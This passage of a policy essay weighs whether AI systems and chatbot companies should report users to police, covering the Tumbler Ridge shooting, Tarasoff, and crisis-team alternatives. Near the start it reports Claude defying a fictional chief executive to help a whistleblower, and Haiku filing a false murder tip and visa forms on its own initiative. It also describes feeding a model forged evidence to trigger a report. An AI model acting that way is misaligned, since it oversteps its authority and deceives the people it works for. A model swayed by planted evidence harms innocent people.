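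Newer models still behave in related ways in some test scenarios. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm. A fictional version of the company's chief executive rejected the evidence and told it to stop, but Claude continued and helped an employee blow the whistle. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, count coaching whistleblowers among the failures they found in leading models. For those who think a person must check each report, coaching is less worrying than a direct email to the authorities, because the employee still decides whether to send anything and will usually know things about the company that the model does not.

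### What developers tell their models

In the current version of its constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes how the model should behave and why, Anthropic tells Claude to treat reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorization as more or less ruled out for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for dealing with AI whistleblowers. Claude may still object to a task or refuse it. If someone's life is at risk, it should point the user to emergency services, so a person decides whether to call.

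OpenAI has a comparable rule in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. The late 2025 version says models must not adopt certain goals of their own, including enforcing the law or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism.

Both rules are stricter than this view, which would let a model draft a report as long as a person approved it. The companies can still make referrals themselves, and OpenAI's staff review flagged conversations before the company makes one. Judging by these rules, neither company wants its model to contact police on its own.

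The rules have gaps, however. A ban on unauthorized whistleblowing does not obviously cover what Haiku did, since the model was filling in a form as an exercise it had set itself and was not trying to expose anyone. It did break Anthropic's general requirement that Claude be honest. Fortune quotes the company's explanation for most of the incidents, which it calls "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the obstacle when it should stop. That explanation fits the murder tip poorly, because the model is not known to have faced any obstacle.

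Written guidance also binds only the developers who write it. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can give it other instructions. For these reasons, a technical limit is more useful than written guidance. One example is a browser tool that won't submit a form until a person clicks to allow it.

### Feeding a model false evidence

Someone could also plant the misleading information that Anthropic warns about. If a model reports wrongdoing that it finds in documents, a person who wants someone else reported can give it false documents.

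False evidence is harder to guard against than a command hidden in a file, which works only if the model obeys a stranger. Developers can train models to ignore such commands, with some success. But a model can follow all its instructions and still be fooled by false evidence. If it reads what looks like proof that a man is planning to kill his family, it draws the same conclusion an honest reader would. Opus 4 did much the same in tests where Anthropic's own staff had made up the evidence.

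The resulting report would stem from malice, but the model would not be trying to deceive police. A call-taker has some chance of noticing that a human hoaxer's story keeps changing or that the caller has a grudge. The model's report would show no grudge, and it would match the documents because it was based on them.

A human check helps here only if the reviewer uses information from outside the documents, because the forged messages alone give them no more evidence than the model had. A reviewer who phones the supposed victim might learn the truth in a minute, and so might a manager who knows the accused and can see that the messages are nothing like him.

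A stricter rule, under which a model never contacts police on its own, does better against this threat because forged evidence can't trigger a report from the model. Companies can still refer conversations to police, and a reviewer may see a frightening conversation without being able to tell whether the account's owner typed it.

### How fast police move, and how often someone dies

The second premise is true of only some reports. In Wichita, officers heard the alert while the hoax caller was still on the phone, but Haiku's tip stayed in a website's records for eleven weeks. Both would count as reports of violence, but the Wichita call went to a dispatcher and described a killer with hostages, while Haiku's tip did neither.

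Checking every AI report before police see it will take a lot of effort on reports that police have plenty of time to check themselves. The case for a prior check is strongest when a report describes violence that is happening now or about to happen at an occupied address. But those are also the cases where delay does the most harm if the report is true.

On the third premise, nobody disputes that an armed response can kill, but people disagree about how much weight to give such a rare outcome. By rough estimates, one swatting call in every 1,500 to 5,000 ends in a death. At that rate, if AI companies sent police 10,000 mistaken reports that brought an armed response, between two and seven people would die. Mistaken AI reports might be less deadly than hoaxes, which callers word to cause alarm. But a chatbot company's report is more likely than the average hoax to send police to a home, where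 the danger is probably greater.

Ten thousand false reports is not an absurd number for a chatbot with several hundred million users, since it would mean one for every few tens of thousands of them. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models*, an essay on Claude's reporting behavior, warns of "false positives going through the roof and endangering living people." It expects them to harm people who are merely curious or who think unconventionally. The essay gives no figures, but the concern is reasonable because few users plan violence.

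### What a person can find, and how long it takes

Reviewers can catch some kinds of error more easily than others. If an AI claims to have seen the violence, anyone who knows that an AI wrote the report can tell that the claim is false. Recognizing that a murder plot comes from a novel may take ten minutes of reading, because the explanation could be forty messages earlier. The conversation won't show that an address is out of date, and in an emergency reviewers may not have time to check it elsewhere.

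The fourth premise is only that a person can often find the error, which is probably true. But reviewers may become less alert after many false alarms. The check could also make a bad report more dangerous, because police who know that a company's safety staff approved it may trust it more than an anonymous call, even if the staff only read the chat. Companies should therefore tell police what the reviewer checked and what remains unknown.

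The fifth premise, about delay, is the most open to attack. Critics of OpenAI point to the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, because the company had banned the attacker's account months earlier and had not told police. But OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account and decided that it did not meet the company's threshold for referral, so police were not told because of the threshold rather than the time the review took. Someone can consistently want a person to check every report and want companies to report more of what they find.

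The rule is hardest to defend when a credible threat to kill someone within the hour arrives at three in the morning. A large company can pay reviewers to work overnight, but a small firm that has connected an AI agent to its customers' messages may have nobody awake to check the report. The report would then wait until morning, and if the threat is real, someone could die. Supporters of the rule can answer that such a firm should not screen for violence unless it can staff the job, or that it should pass urgent alerts to a shared center with reviewers on duty. Either answer is workable, but both make the rule more expensive than it first appears.

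### Why a human caller needs no approval

Anyone can phone in a report of a gunman without having the call approved first. Ronald Ritchie told 911 that John Crawford was pointing a rifle at shoppers, and Crawford died. A false report is no less dangerous when it comes from a person, so holding software to a stricter standard than a careless caller can seem arbitrary.

Emergency lines are open to everyone partly because the caller is so often the victim, or is watching the victim. It would be cruel to make a woman wait for approval while someone breaks down her door. An AI system is almost never the one in danger, and a user or an operator could usually look at its report. If a person in danger asks an assistant to call for help, that person has already vouched for the story, so the rule should treat the report as checked.

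Phones that detect car crashes can call emergency services by themselves, but they first run a short countdown during which the owner can cancel. This human check takes only seconds, and if the owner does nothing, the call goes through. That default makes sense when the call brings an ambulance, but less sense when it brings officers who expect a gunman.

Call-takers can also ask a human witness where they are standing and exactly what they saw. The woman who reported Henry Louis Gates Jr. described a much more innocent scene once someone asked her. Haiku's tip gave police no way to ask questions. Even if they could have, a model that has invented one recollection may well invent details to support it.

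Ritchie made one mistaken call, but a fault in a model is present in every copy of it, so the same mistake can recur until someone notices. The visa forms are a small example, with one application in May and 19 more in August. A person who had to approve each submission would probably have asked about the first.

If a named person must approve each report, that person can also be held responsible for it. Tyler Barriss is serving 20 years for his hoaxes, but no court can imprison a model, and Philadelphia's police could do little to Anthropic beyond issuing a stern public statement. This is a good reason to make somebody responsible, but legislators could do that without requiring a check, for example by making companies pay for the harm their false reports cause.

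The objection would be much stronger if AI reports were more accurate than ordinary emergency calls, because it would then be odd to delay the more accurate reports and act at once on the less accurate ones. Nobody has published a comparison of the two. Police forces could begin one by recording which reports came from AI systems and what officers found on arrival.

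## The view that threats should reach police sooner

People who want threats to reach police sooner object to what a reviewer must find before making a report, but seldom to having a person read the threats first. If reviewers may refer only a credible and imminent plan, they will miss people who are dangerous but not ready yet, and people who are ready but never type the plan out. Someone may then die because a company kept quiet, and that death matters as much as one caused by a false report. Supporters add that police can look up information a company can't, and that each extra round of review delays that search.

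Most of them have one case in mind.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. Some of the posts described scenarios of gun violence, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026). Staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell police. They banned it but did not refer it to police. OpenAI said the ban was for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities," according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*.

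On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. At her former school in Tumbler Ridge, she then killed an educational assistant, five students aged 12 and 13, and finally herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the ban ten days after the shooting, and Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned the company to Ottawa.

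O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon on 26 February that reviewers in June had found no "credible and imminent planning". She said the company had since loosened its criteria with help from experts in mental health, behavior and policing, and would now refer the same account to police. She promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. The shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

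O'Leary dated the work with those experts to "several months ago," so it seems to have begun before the shooting. A company that loosens its threshold can apply the new one to accounts it has recently banned. Her letter gives no sign that OpenAI did this, though it would have been an easy way to find the June account before the shooting.

A rule that a person must check every AI report would have changed nothing here, because people did check. British Columbia's lawsuit, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, alleges that members of the safety team recommended calling police and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The Canadian Press, summarizing the *Journal*'s February story, reported only that employees "considered" alerting the authorities. If the lawsuit is right, the reviewers judged the account correctly and their superiors did not.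 If the Canadian Press version is right, the reviewers applied a threshold that was too high, and an extra reviewer using the same threshold would probably have reached the same answer.

Altman has apologized publicly. The province alleges in its lawsuit that the promised reforms never followed, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

### How OpenAI's wording changed

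OpenAI's published policy has changed since the summer of the ban. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quoted the August 2025 policy, under which OpenAI "may refer" a case to police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others." In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

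The newer sentence omits "may," and a "risk of harm" is broader than a "threat of serious physical harm." "Credible" is new to the public wording, but O'Leary says reviewers were already applying that standard in June 2025. The more flexible criteria probably matter more in practice than any of these wording changes.

OpenAI's published sentence still includes the word "imminent". The attack came at least seven months after the ban, so reviewers who saw nothing imminent in June were right in the ordinary sense of the word. Yet OpenAI says it would now refer that account, so it must be using "imminent" loosely, and a reviewer who took the sentence literally could make the same decision again. Supporters of earlier reporting would do better to ask for a threshold based on how likely an attack is and how many people it might kill, with the date affecting only how fast police need to move.

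It is hard to tell how far practice has moved. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but it gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many led to charges. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to particular statistics. Anthropic has published no threshold for referrals, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), though it made two within six weeks in 2026.

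### What police can find out

A reviewer at a chatbot company has the conversation and some account details. Police can check whether officers have been to the address before, whether a court has issued a protection order and, in Canada, whether anyone in the household has a firearms license. They can also talk to the people around the user.

A Florida case from 2026 shows how much this can add. A 25-year-old financial analyst wrote to ChatGPT about a former girlfriend for two months, eventually describing plans to rape and kill her. OpenAI told the FBI, which gave the messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office in May. Officers first visited the woman to check whether she was safe. She had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her directly, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The screenshots corroborated the report, and OpenAI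 had no way to get them. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years of probation.

He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reported that his lawyer later said he owned no guns. A reviewer could not have learned which was true by rereading the chat.

The case supports making referrals more than it supports lowering the threshold. The man had identified his intended victim, described a method and written that he would kill her by the end of the month, so he would surely have met the August 2025 test too. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threat.

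Police can also ask OpenAI for a user's data in an emergency without a warrant. But they have to know about the emergency first, because OpenAI's policy (2026) requires them to describe it and explain why there is no time for legal process. Governments made 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The company made about seven times as many referrals in the following three months. Often only the company will know about a threat typed to a chatbot, and in those cases police can't make an emergency request until the company tells them.

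Further delays come after the company has decided to report a threat. In the Florida case, the sheriff's office had the messages for about six days before the arrest, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). In a Brazilian case, OpenAI's information went to the FBI, then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and only then to investigators. If a company uses most of the available time on its own review, the agencies that handle the report afterward have little time left.

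### Lawsuits and bills

No general American law requires chatbot companies to report threats. The Stored Communications Act allows companies to share user data voluntarily in an emergency but, as APPSO notes, does not set a safety standard that they must meet. People who want to hold OpenAI responsible for not reporting threats have therefore gone to court.

Witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting announced 30 new lawsuits in early September 2026. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called OpenAI's departure from a mediation process "inexcusable and disgraceful," according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September the province filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. It seeks damages, partly to pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and an order changing how OpenAI handles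 conversations that could lead to violence.

The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is a fair claim, but whether a call would have prevented it depends on what police would have done in June 2025 about a teenager who had written disturbing things and, as far as OpenAI could see, planned nothing soon. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company has refused to give the province the messages, so outsiders can't judge how alarming they were.

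Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot services to have procedures for users in crisis (DLA Piper, 2026). The commission would issue guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP that someone may be about to commit a serious act (Government of Canada, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*). Companies would also have to publish their procedures for going to police and how often they use them (McCarthy Tétrault, *Bill C-34*), which would provide some of the figures OpenAI left out in October.

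Guidelines are weaker than a duty, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). The bill also would not require companies to search for harmful content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. A company that never scanned its users' chats would have few threats to report, so it might find compliance easier than OpenAI, which does scan them. Any serious duty to report has to address this, or it will reward companies for not scanning chats.

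Civil libertarians worry about the opposite incentive. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* points to unclear obligations backed by penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company that can be fined that much for staying silent, but faces no penalty for a mistaken referral, will send police its doubtful cases. The government acknowledges that privacy is at stake. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled on 19 October, lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill engages.

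One proposal falls between imposing a duty to report and letting the company decide. In late February, Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether police should hear about them, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy. This would take the decision away from executives with a business to protect, but it would also add another review.

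### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

American courts have dealt with a similar problem involving therapists. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the campus hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They did, but they thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

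Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they decide, or should have decided by professional standards, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps the circumstances call for. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. California's legislature later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist can now meet it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

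The analogy between therapists and chatbot companies is somewhat persuasive. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and Altman has called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy that a therapist's patients have. That privacy has an exception for threats of violence, so it would be hard for him to object to a similar exception for ChatGPT.

A therapist, however, meets the patient, is trained to assess people, and can ask what the patient meant. OpenAI's reviewers read a stranger's words and never speak to that person. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a judge might well decide that a software company has no such relationship with each of its hundreds of millions of users.

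Even if the analogy holds, it supports earlier reporting less than its advocates want. Under California's narrowed rule, a therapist has no duty to warn anyone if the patient names no identifiable victim, whereas OpenAI's current criteria already allow a referral when the user mentions no target. The facts of *Tarasoff* also count against the idea that a call to the police is enough. The police received a call about two months before the killing, but they released Poddar after meeting him, and nobody called Tarasoff herself.

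A duty to report may also discourage people from talking. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duties to warn for therapists, and estimated in 2014 that the mandatory ones raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided patients who had them. One study of this kind can't settle the matter, and a chatbot doesn't treat people as a therapist does. But a user who expects a visit from the police may also stop typing threats while still planning violence.

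### Cars and phones that call for help

Some machines already contact emergency services without human approval, and they are the best precedent for letting AI reports through unchecked. Since 31 March 2018, European Union rules have required new models of cars and light vans to carry eCall, which dials the emergency number 112 when sensors detect a serious crash. The car transmits its location, the time and its direction of travel, then opens a voice line so that a call-taker can speak to whoever is inside. The European Commission expected eCall to speed up emergency response by about 40% in towns and 50% in the countryside, where an unconscious driver might otherwise lie unnoticed for a long time.

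Legislators accepted that some of these calls would be false. After Apple added crash detection to its phones and watches in 2022, emergency centers near American ski resorts received many automatic calls that winter from the devices of skiers who had fallen or stopped suddenly but were unhurt. The center in Summit County, Colorado, received dozens in a single week. Dispatchers spent hours confirming that nobody was hurt before Apple adjusted its software.

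So no general principle requires a machine to wait for a person to check its report. But a crash sensor measures something that has just happened to the car or phone it is in, whereas a classifier predicts what someone may do later from their words. With eCall, the call-taker can also ask the driver within seconds whether there has been a crash. A call-taker who receives a flagged chat can't talk to the intended victim on the same line, and would learn little by asking the suspect.

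The larger difference is who responds. Crash calls mainly bring ambulances and rescue crews, though police may come to direct traffic. A skier who is fine spends a few embarrassing minutes talking to the ski patrol.

### More visits to innocent people

A lower threshold will send police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Critics raised this objection as soon as OpenAI disclosed its policy in 2025. Many of the people Al-Sibai quotes or describes thought that armed officers, often with little training in calming people down, would make a mental health crisis worse.

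Rough arithmetic favours this view. Suppose a mistaken referral is as likely to kill someone as an average swatting call, which the rough estimate given earlier puts at one death per 1,500 to 5,000 calls. Suppose also that when a report is true, police prevent one killing in ten. Both are guesses. If *p* is the chance that a referred user would otherwise kill someone, each referral prevents *p*/10 deaths on average and causes at most about 1/1,500 of a death. Counting deaths alone, referrals do more good than harm when *p* is above roughly 1 in 150. OpenAI's 200 referrals would have met that threshold if one or two of the users would otherwise have killed someone.

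The result is sensitive to the assumed death rate, though. If armed visits to homes are ten times as deadly as the average hoax, *p* has to be about one in 15, and the 200 referrals would need to include about 13 killers. Reviewers presumably refer the most alarming cases already, so a lower threshold will add cases that are less dangerous than the average. The calculation also omits every harm short of death. The Brazilian suspect, a farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his young son, spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. The Florida investigators had only one side too. A chatbot's replies would show most clearly whether it had been helping a user write a crime story, so a company that wants to refer more cases should at least send the whole exchange.

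Supporters reply that police need not send armed officers every time they receive a referral. They can check their records, telephone a relative or make a welfare check in daylight, as the Florida officers did when they began with the woman rather than the suspect. Earlier reporting makes this easier. If police learn of a threat months before an attack, two officers have time to visit and ask about guns, but with an hour's notice there is time only for an armed response. Supporters therefore argue that if only imminent threats are reported, police will receive the cases in which they have the fewest safe options.

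It is a good reply, but it depends on police using the time. The company that makes a referral does not choose who goes to the door, and police could respond to an alarming summary by sending an armed team, even if the threat has no date. Even a quiet visit carries some risk. The officers who killed Robert Dotson in Farmington had knocked and announced themselves, and were about to leave.

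## The view that someone other than the police should be told first

Because even a quiet police visit can go wrong, some critics would send many AI reports first to a relative, a contact the user has chosen, a crisis line or an unarmed crisis team. They would involve the police only if that fails or an attack on someone else looks likely.

John Whitehead of the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties organization, objects to police welfare checks in general. He writes that "even the most benign encounters with police can have fatal consequences," and that the danger is greater for people in a mental health crisis or with a disability officers may not notice. One of his examples is Gay Plack, a 57-year-old Virginia woman with bipolar disorder. By his account, two officers sent to check on her entered her home uninvited and kicked open her locked bedroom door, and the visit ended with her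 death. Al-Sibai quotes two reactions to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that it might report users to police. The novelist John Darnielle replied sarcastically, "That'll surely help," and Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about confidentiality because criminal defense lawyers often write about crimes.

The practical case for this view is that a sister or roommate often knows things that a reviewer or police officer doesn't, such as whether the user writes horror stories or has just lost a job. Mistakes also do less harm, because a false alert leads to an awkward phone call. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would stop swatters from using ChatGPT to get their targets raided. Such a hoax would be unlikely to get anyone shot if the alert went only to the target's sister.

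### OpenAI's alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In its August post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company disclosed that it might refer threats against others to police, but wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the same policy a week later.

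The exception narrowed for teenagers that autumn, when OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to their child's. If its software detects possible signs of serious self-harm, trained reviewers decide whether to alert the parents. Alerted parents get an email, a text message and a push notification but can't read the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions sharing information with emergency responders as well as parents. HLTH (2025) reported that the company was working on ways to reach police or emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and nobody could reach the parents. It also reported that OpenAI would rather alert parents unnecessarily than miss a real emergency. A low threshold is much easier to defend when a false alarm worries a parent than when it brings armed officers.

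Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. When the software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small, specially trained team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message.

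The contact learns that suicide came up and that the user may need someone to check in, but sees none of the chat. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose unless the user has first received the warning. OpenAI describes no such warning before a police referral, and giving one could tip off a user who is planning an attack.

The help page also says the feature is "not an emergency service." The contact may be asleep, and a user who has nobody to trust can't use the feature. ChatGPT offers everyone the number of a crisis line, but the user has to call it. Callers don't need to give their name, although OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* warns that a line may involve emergency services if someone is in immediate danger.

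All of these alerts concern self-harm. If a man writes that he wants to kill a colleague, OpenAI may ban him or refer him to police, but the trusted-contact feature won't alert the brother he chose as his contact.

### Atatiana Jefferson and other deaths after welfare checks

Early on 12 October 2019, James Smith of Fort Worth, Texas, noticed that his neighbors' doors were open and called a non-emergency police line. The Texas Tribune (2022) describes this as a request for a wellness, or welfare, check. Smith said he hadn't seen anyone moving around and that open doors were unusual so late at night. KERA News' *How A Neighbor's Intended Welfare Check For Atatiana Jefferson Turned Tragic* (2019) quotes the dispatcher telling officers that the caller had reported the front doors open. The call had become an "open structure" call, a label that covers both a door left open by accident and a burglary.

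The label changed how the officers approached the house. According to The Texas Tribune, they would have knocked first on a wellness check, but on an open structure call they park some distance away and approach with caution. Inside, Atatiana Jefferson, 28, was up late playing video games with her eight-year-old nephew. He later said the door was open to let out smoke from cooking hamburgers, CBS News reported. Officer Aaron Dean walked around to the back and, without saying he was a police officer, shouted at Jefferson through a window to put her hands up and shot her within seconds.

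Jefferson had a gun but did not fire it. Dean testified that he believed a burglary was under way and that he saw the gun pointed at him. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, and he received a sentence of 11 years and 10 months.

The officers were not carrying out a welfare check when Jefferson died, and someone who defends welfare checks could fairly say that a knock on the door might have saved her. But Smith asked for a friendly visit and could not control whether police made one. A chatbot company that asked for a welfare check would have no more control, since a call-taker could still choose a more alarming label, as in the Gates case. A phone call to the house would probably have cleared up Smith's worry in a minute.

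*National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) estimates that American police shot 1,769 people a year from 2015 to 2020, 55% of them fatally. Shootings after well-being checks were among the most likely to be fatal. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,454 people shot in encounters involving mental illness, suicidal behavior or substance use. Police had come for a well-being check in 91 of those cases.

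Two-thirds of the 2,454 died. If the same share of the 91 died, that would be about 60 deaths in six years, or ten a year. The full number is higher, because the count leaves out people like Jefferson, who had no such symptoms. The risk per visit is unknown without the number of welfare checks that police made, and it may well be very small.

Deaths are also a small part of the harm. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) describes an investigation of mental health crises in 16 cities. The investigation found that police used non-fatal force, such as a Taser or a beating, against 78 people for every encounter that ended in a death. Black people, especially men, experienced such force far more often than their share of the population would predict.

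Ward and colleagues found a clinician or other civilian responder at the scene of only 1% of the shootings they studied. Sending clinicians more often might not have prevented many of the rest, because 81% of the people shot had behaved violently toward others or threatened to, and 49% had a gun. A crisis team would have stayed away from most of those scenes. The best candidates for a different response are the 10% who showed only suicidal or self-harming behavior and the 5% who showed no symptoms, together about 60 people a year.

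### Denver's STAR and later crisis teams

The best-known study of sending someone other than the police comes from Denver. In June 2020 the city began sending a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some 911 calls. The program, Support Team Assistance Response (STAR), ran on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. in eight of the city's 36 police precincts. Its calls included welfare checks and reports of intoxication, trespassing and suicidal people. In six months the team handled 748 incidents, about a third of them at the request of police officers at the scene.

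Dee and Pyne (2022), in *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises*, compared recorded offenses in the six months before and after the launch. To account for anything that affected the whole city equally, such as a pandemic lockdown, they compared the change in the eight STAR precincts with the change in the other 28. Reports of the minor offenses the program targeted fell by 34% relative to the other precincts. They found no detectable change in more serious crime.

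Part of that fall is a change in what gets recorded, because a clinician who finds a drunk man in a doorway doesn't record an offense and a police officer might. The man still benefits from having no offense recorded. Dee and Pyne argue that the pilot also prevented some offenses from happening. They estimate that it reduced recorded offenses by nearly 1,400, while the calls the team handled would normally have produced only about 1,050. Offenses also fell at hours when the van was off duty.

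The timing gives some reason to doubt that STAR caused the drop in recorded minor crime. The pilot began a week after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, and it covered central Denver, where large protests took place. Officers who were busy with protests, or reluctant to make minor arrests, could have recorded fewer trespassers even without STAR. The lack of change in serious crime doesn't rule this out, since officers have much less discretion over whether to record a burglary.

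Studies of similar programs have mostly found similar results. *Mobile Crisis Response Teams Support Better Policing* (Davis, Norris and colleagues, 2026) evaluated CAHOOTS in Eugene, Oregon, the longest-running American program of this kind and the model for STAR. When CAHOOTS expanded into new areas and hours, arrests fell by 24 percentage points. But the study also found that most of the extra visits made possible by having a team free had no effect on arrests, and that those calls would otherwise have gone unanswered. The program seems to have been reaching the most urgent cases already. *What is the Best Response?* (Ba, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found fewer crime reports, fewer arrests and faster responses after Durham, North Carolina, diverted nonviolent calls to civilians, some of whom dealt with callers by phone.

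Results were less encouraging in Boulder, Colorado, where so few calls met the team's rules that it made only 246 visits in a year and none on more than half of all days, according to the City of Boulder's *2024-2025 Statistical Report* (2025). The team found few safety problems, and over half its calls ended with the person staying safely in the community. But when a third party reported someone in crisis without knowing where the person was, the team had to bring in police, who could look up an address or locate a phone. Chatbot companies would have the same difficulty.

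These evaluations mainly count arrests, offenses and calls. They are good evidence that civilians can handle many calls without a rise in crime, but weak evidence of how many shootings such teams prevent. Denver activist Alex Landau says that every STAR call handled without police "could potentially be a life saved," and the evaluations do not support a stronger claim. STAR had responded to 25,144 incidents by June 2025 but was still not running around the clock, according to Caring for Denver's *What's next for the police response alternative STAR as it turns 5*, so a report at three in the morning might arrive when nobody is on duty.

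### Whether fear of a police visit stops people confiding

Privacy advocates also argue that users who expect a police visit may stop confiding in a chatbot, even if police never hurt anyone. The company would then learn nothing, and users would lose whatever help the conversation might have offered, including the suggestion to call a crisis line. OpenAI's reason for its self-harm exception, the privacy of these conversations, is similar.

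The evidence for this view is indirect. Griffin Edwards's study of therapists' duties to warn fits the argument, though patients' silence is only one possible explanation for its result. A 2015 National Domestic Violence Hotline survey, described by CityBeat, found that nearly a quarter of women who used its chat service would not call police a second time. Two in three of those who had contacted police were afraid to do so again. But they feared police would disbelieve them or do nothing, which is almost the opposite of fearing an armed response. Women who contact a hotline are also not typical of chatbot users. Ba and colleagues found that people in Durham made more 911 calls after the civilian program began, which may mean they trusted it more. Staff in Boulder said some people engaged more willingly when no police came.

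So the effect is plausible, but its size among chatbot users is unknown. OpenAI could check whether users mention suicide less often after they add a trusted contact, or whether violent confessions became rarer after it announced police referrals in August 2025. A steady rate would count against the argument, though a fall could have causes other than people hiding things.

Alerting a relative instead of the police can still frighten people out of confiding in an AI. A teenager may dread a parent's reaction more than a visit from an officer. Adults choose their own contact and can remove that person at any time, so alerts are less likely to frighten them into silence. But that control also means the alerts will miss many people who want to keep their plans secret.

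### When police are still needed

Crisis teams turn away the calls that most resemble a company's report of planned violence. STAR did not go where there was evidence of weapons, threats or violence, and Boulder's rules were similar. Cities could loosen those rules a little, but two unarmed health workers should not have to confront someone who has written that he is going to shoot people. In the Florida case, police could warn the former girlfriend, collect the threats she had saved and arrest the man. A crisis worker could have warned her and perhaps collected the threats, but could not have arrested him.

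A relative may also be the intended victim, as the farmer's son allegedly was in the Brazilian case, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed her own family first. Intended victims need to know about the threat, as the court held in *Tarasoff*, but they need a different message. OpenAI's sample alert encourages the recipient to contact the user. If a company adapted that wording for violent threats and sent it to the intended victim, it would be encouraging them to contact someone who meant to kill them.

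OpenAI's current practice of telling police about threats to others, and family or friends about threats to oneself, avoids the worst of this, but the two kinds of threat can be hard to separate. Among the people whose shootings Ward and colleagues studied, 34% had shown both self-harming behavior and violence toward others. A reviewer who reads a despairing message about a divorce may have to guess whether the writer is a danger to himself, his wife or both, and whether police hear about him depends on that guess.

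A contact who can't reach the user may call 911 anyway, and the sample alert advises anyone worried about immediate safety to do so. Police would then hear from someone who may know whether there is a gun in the house but has not read any of the conversation.

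## Whether police check a tip before sending armed officers

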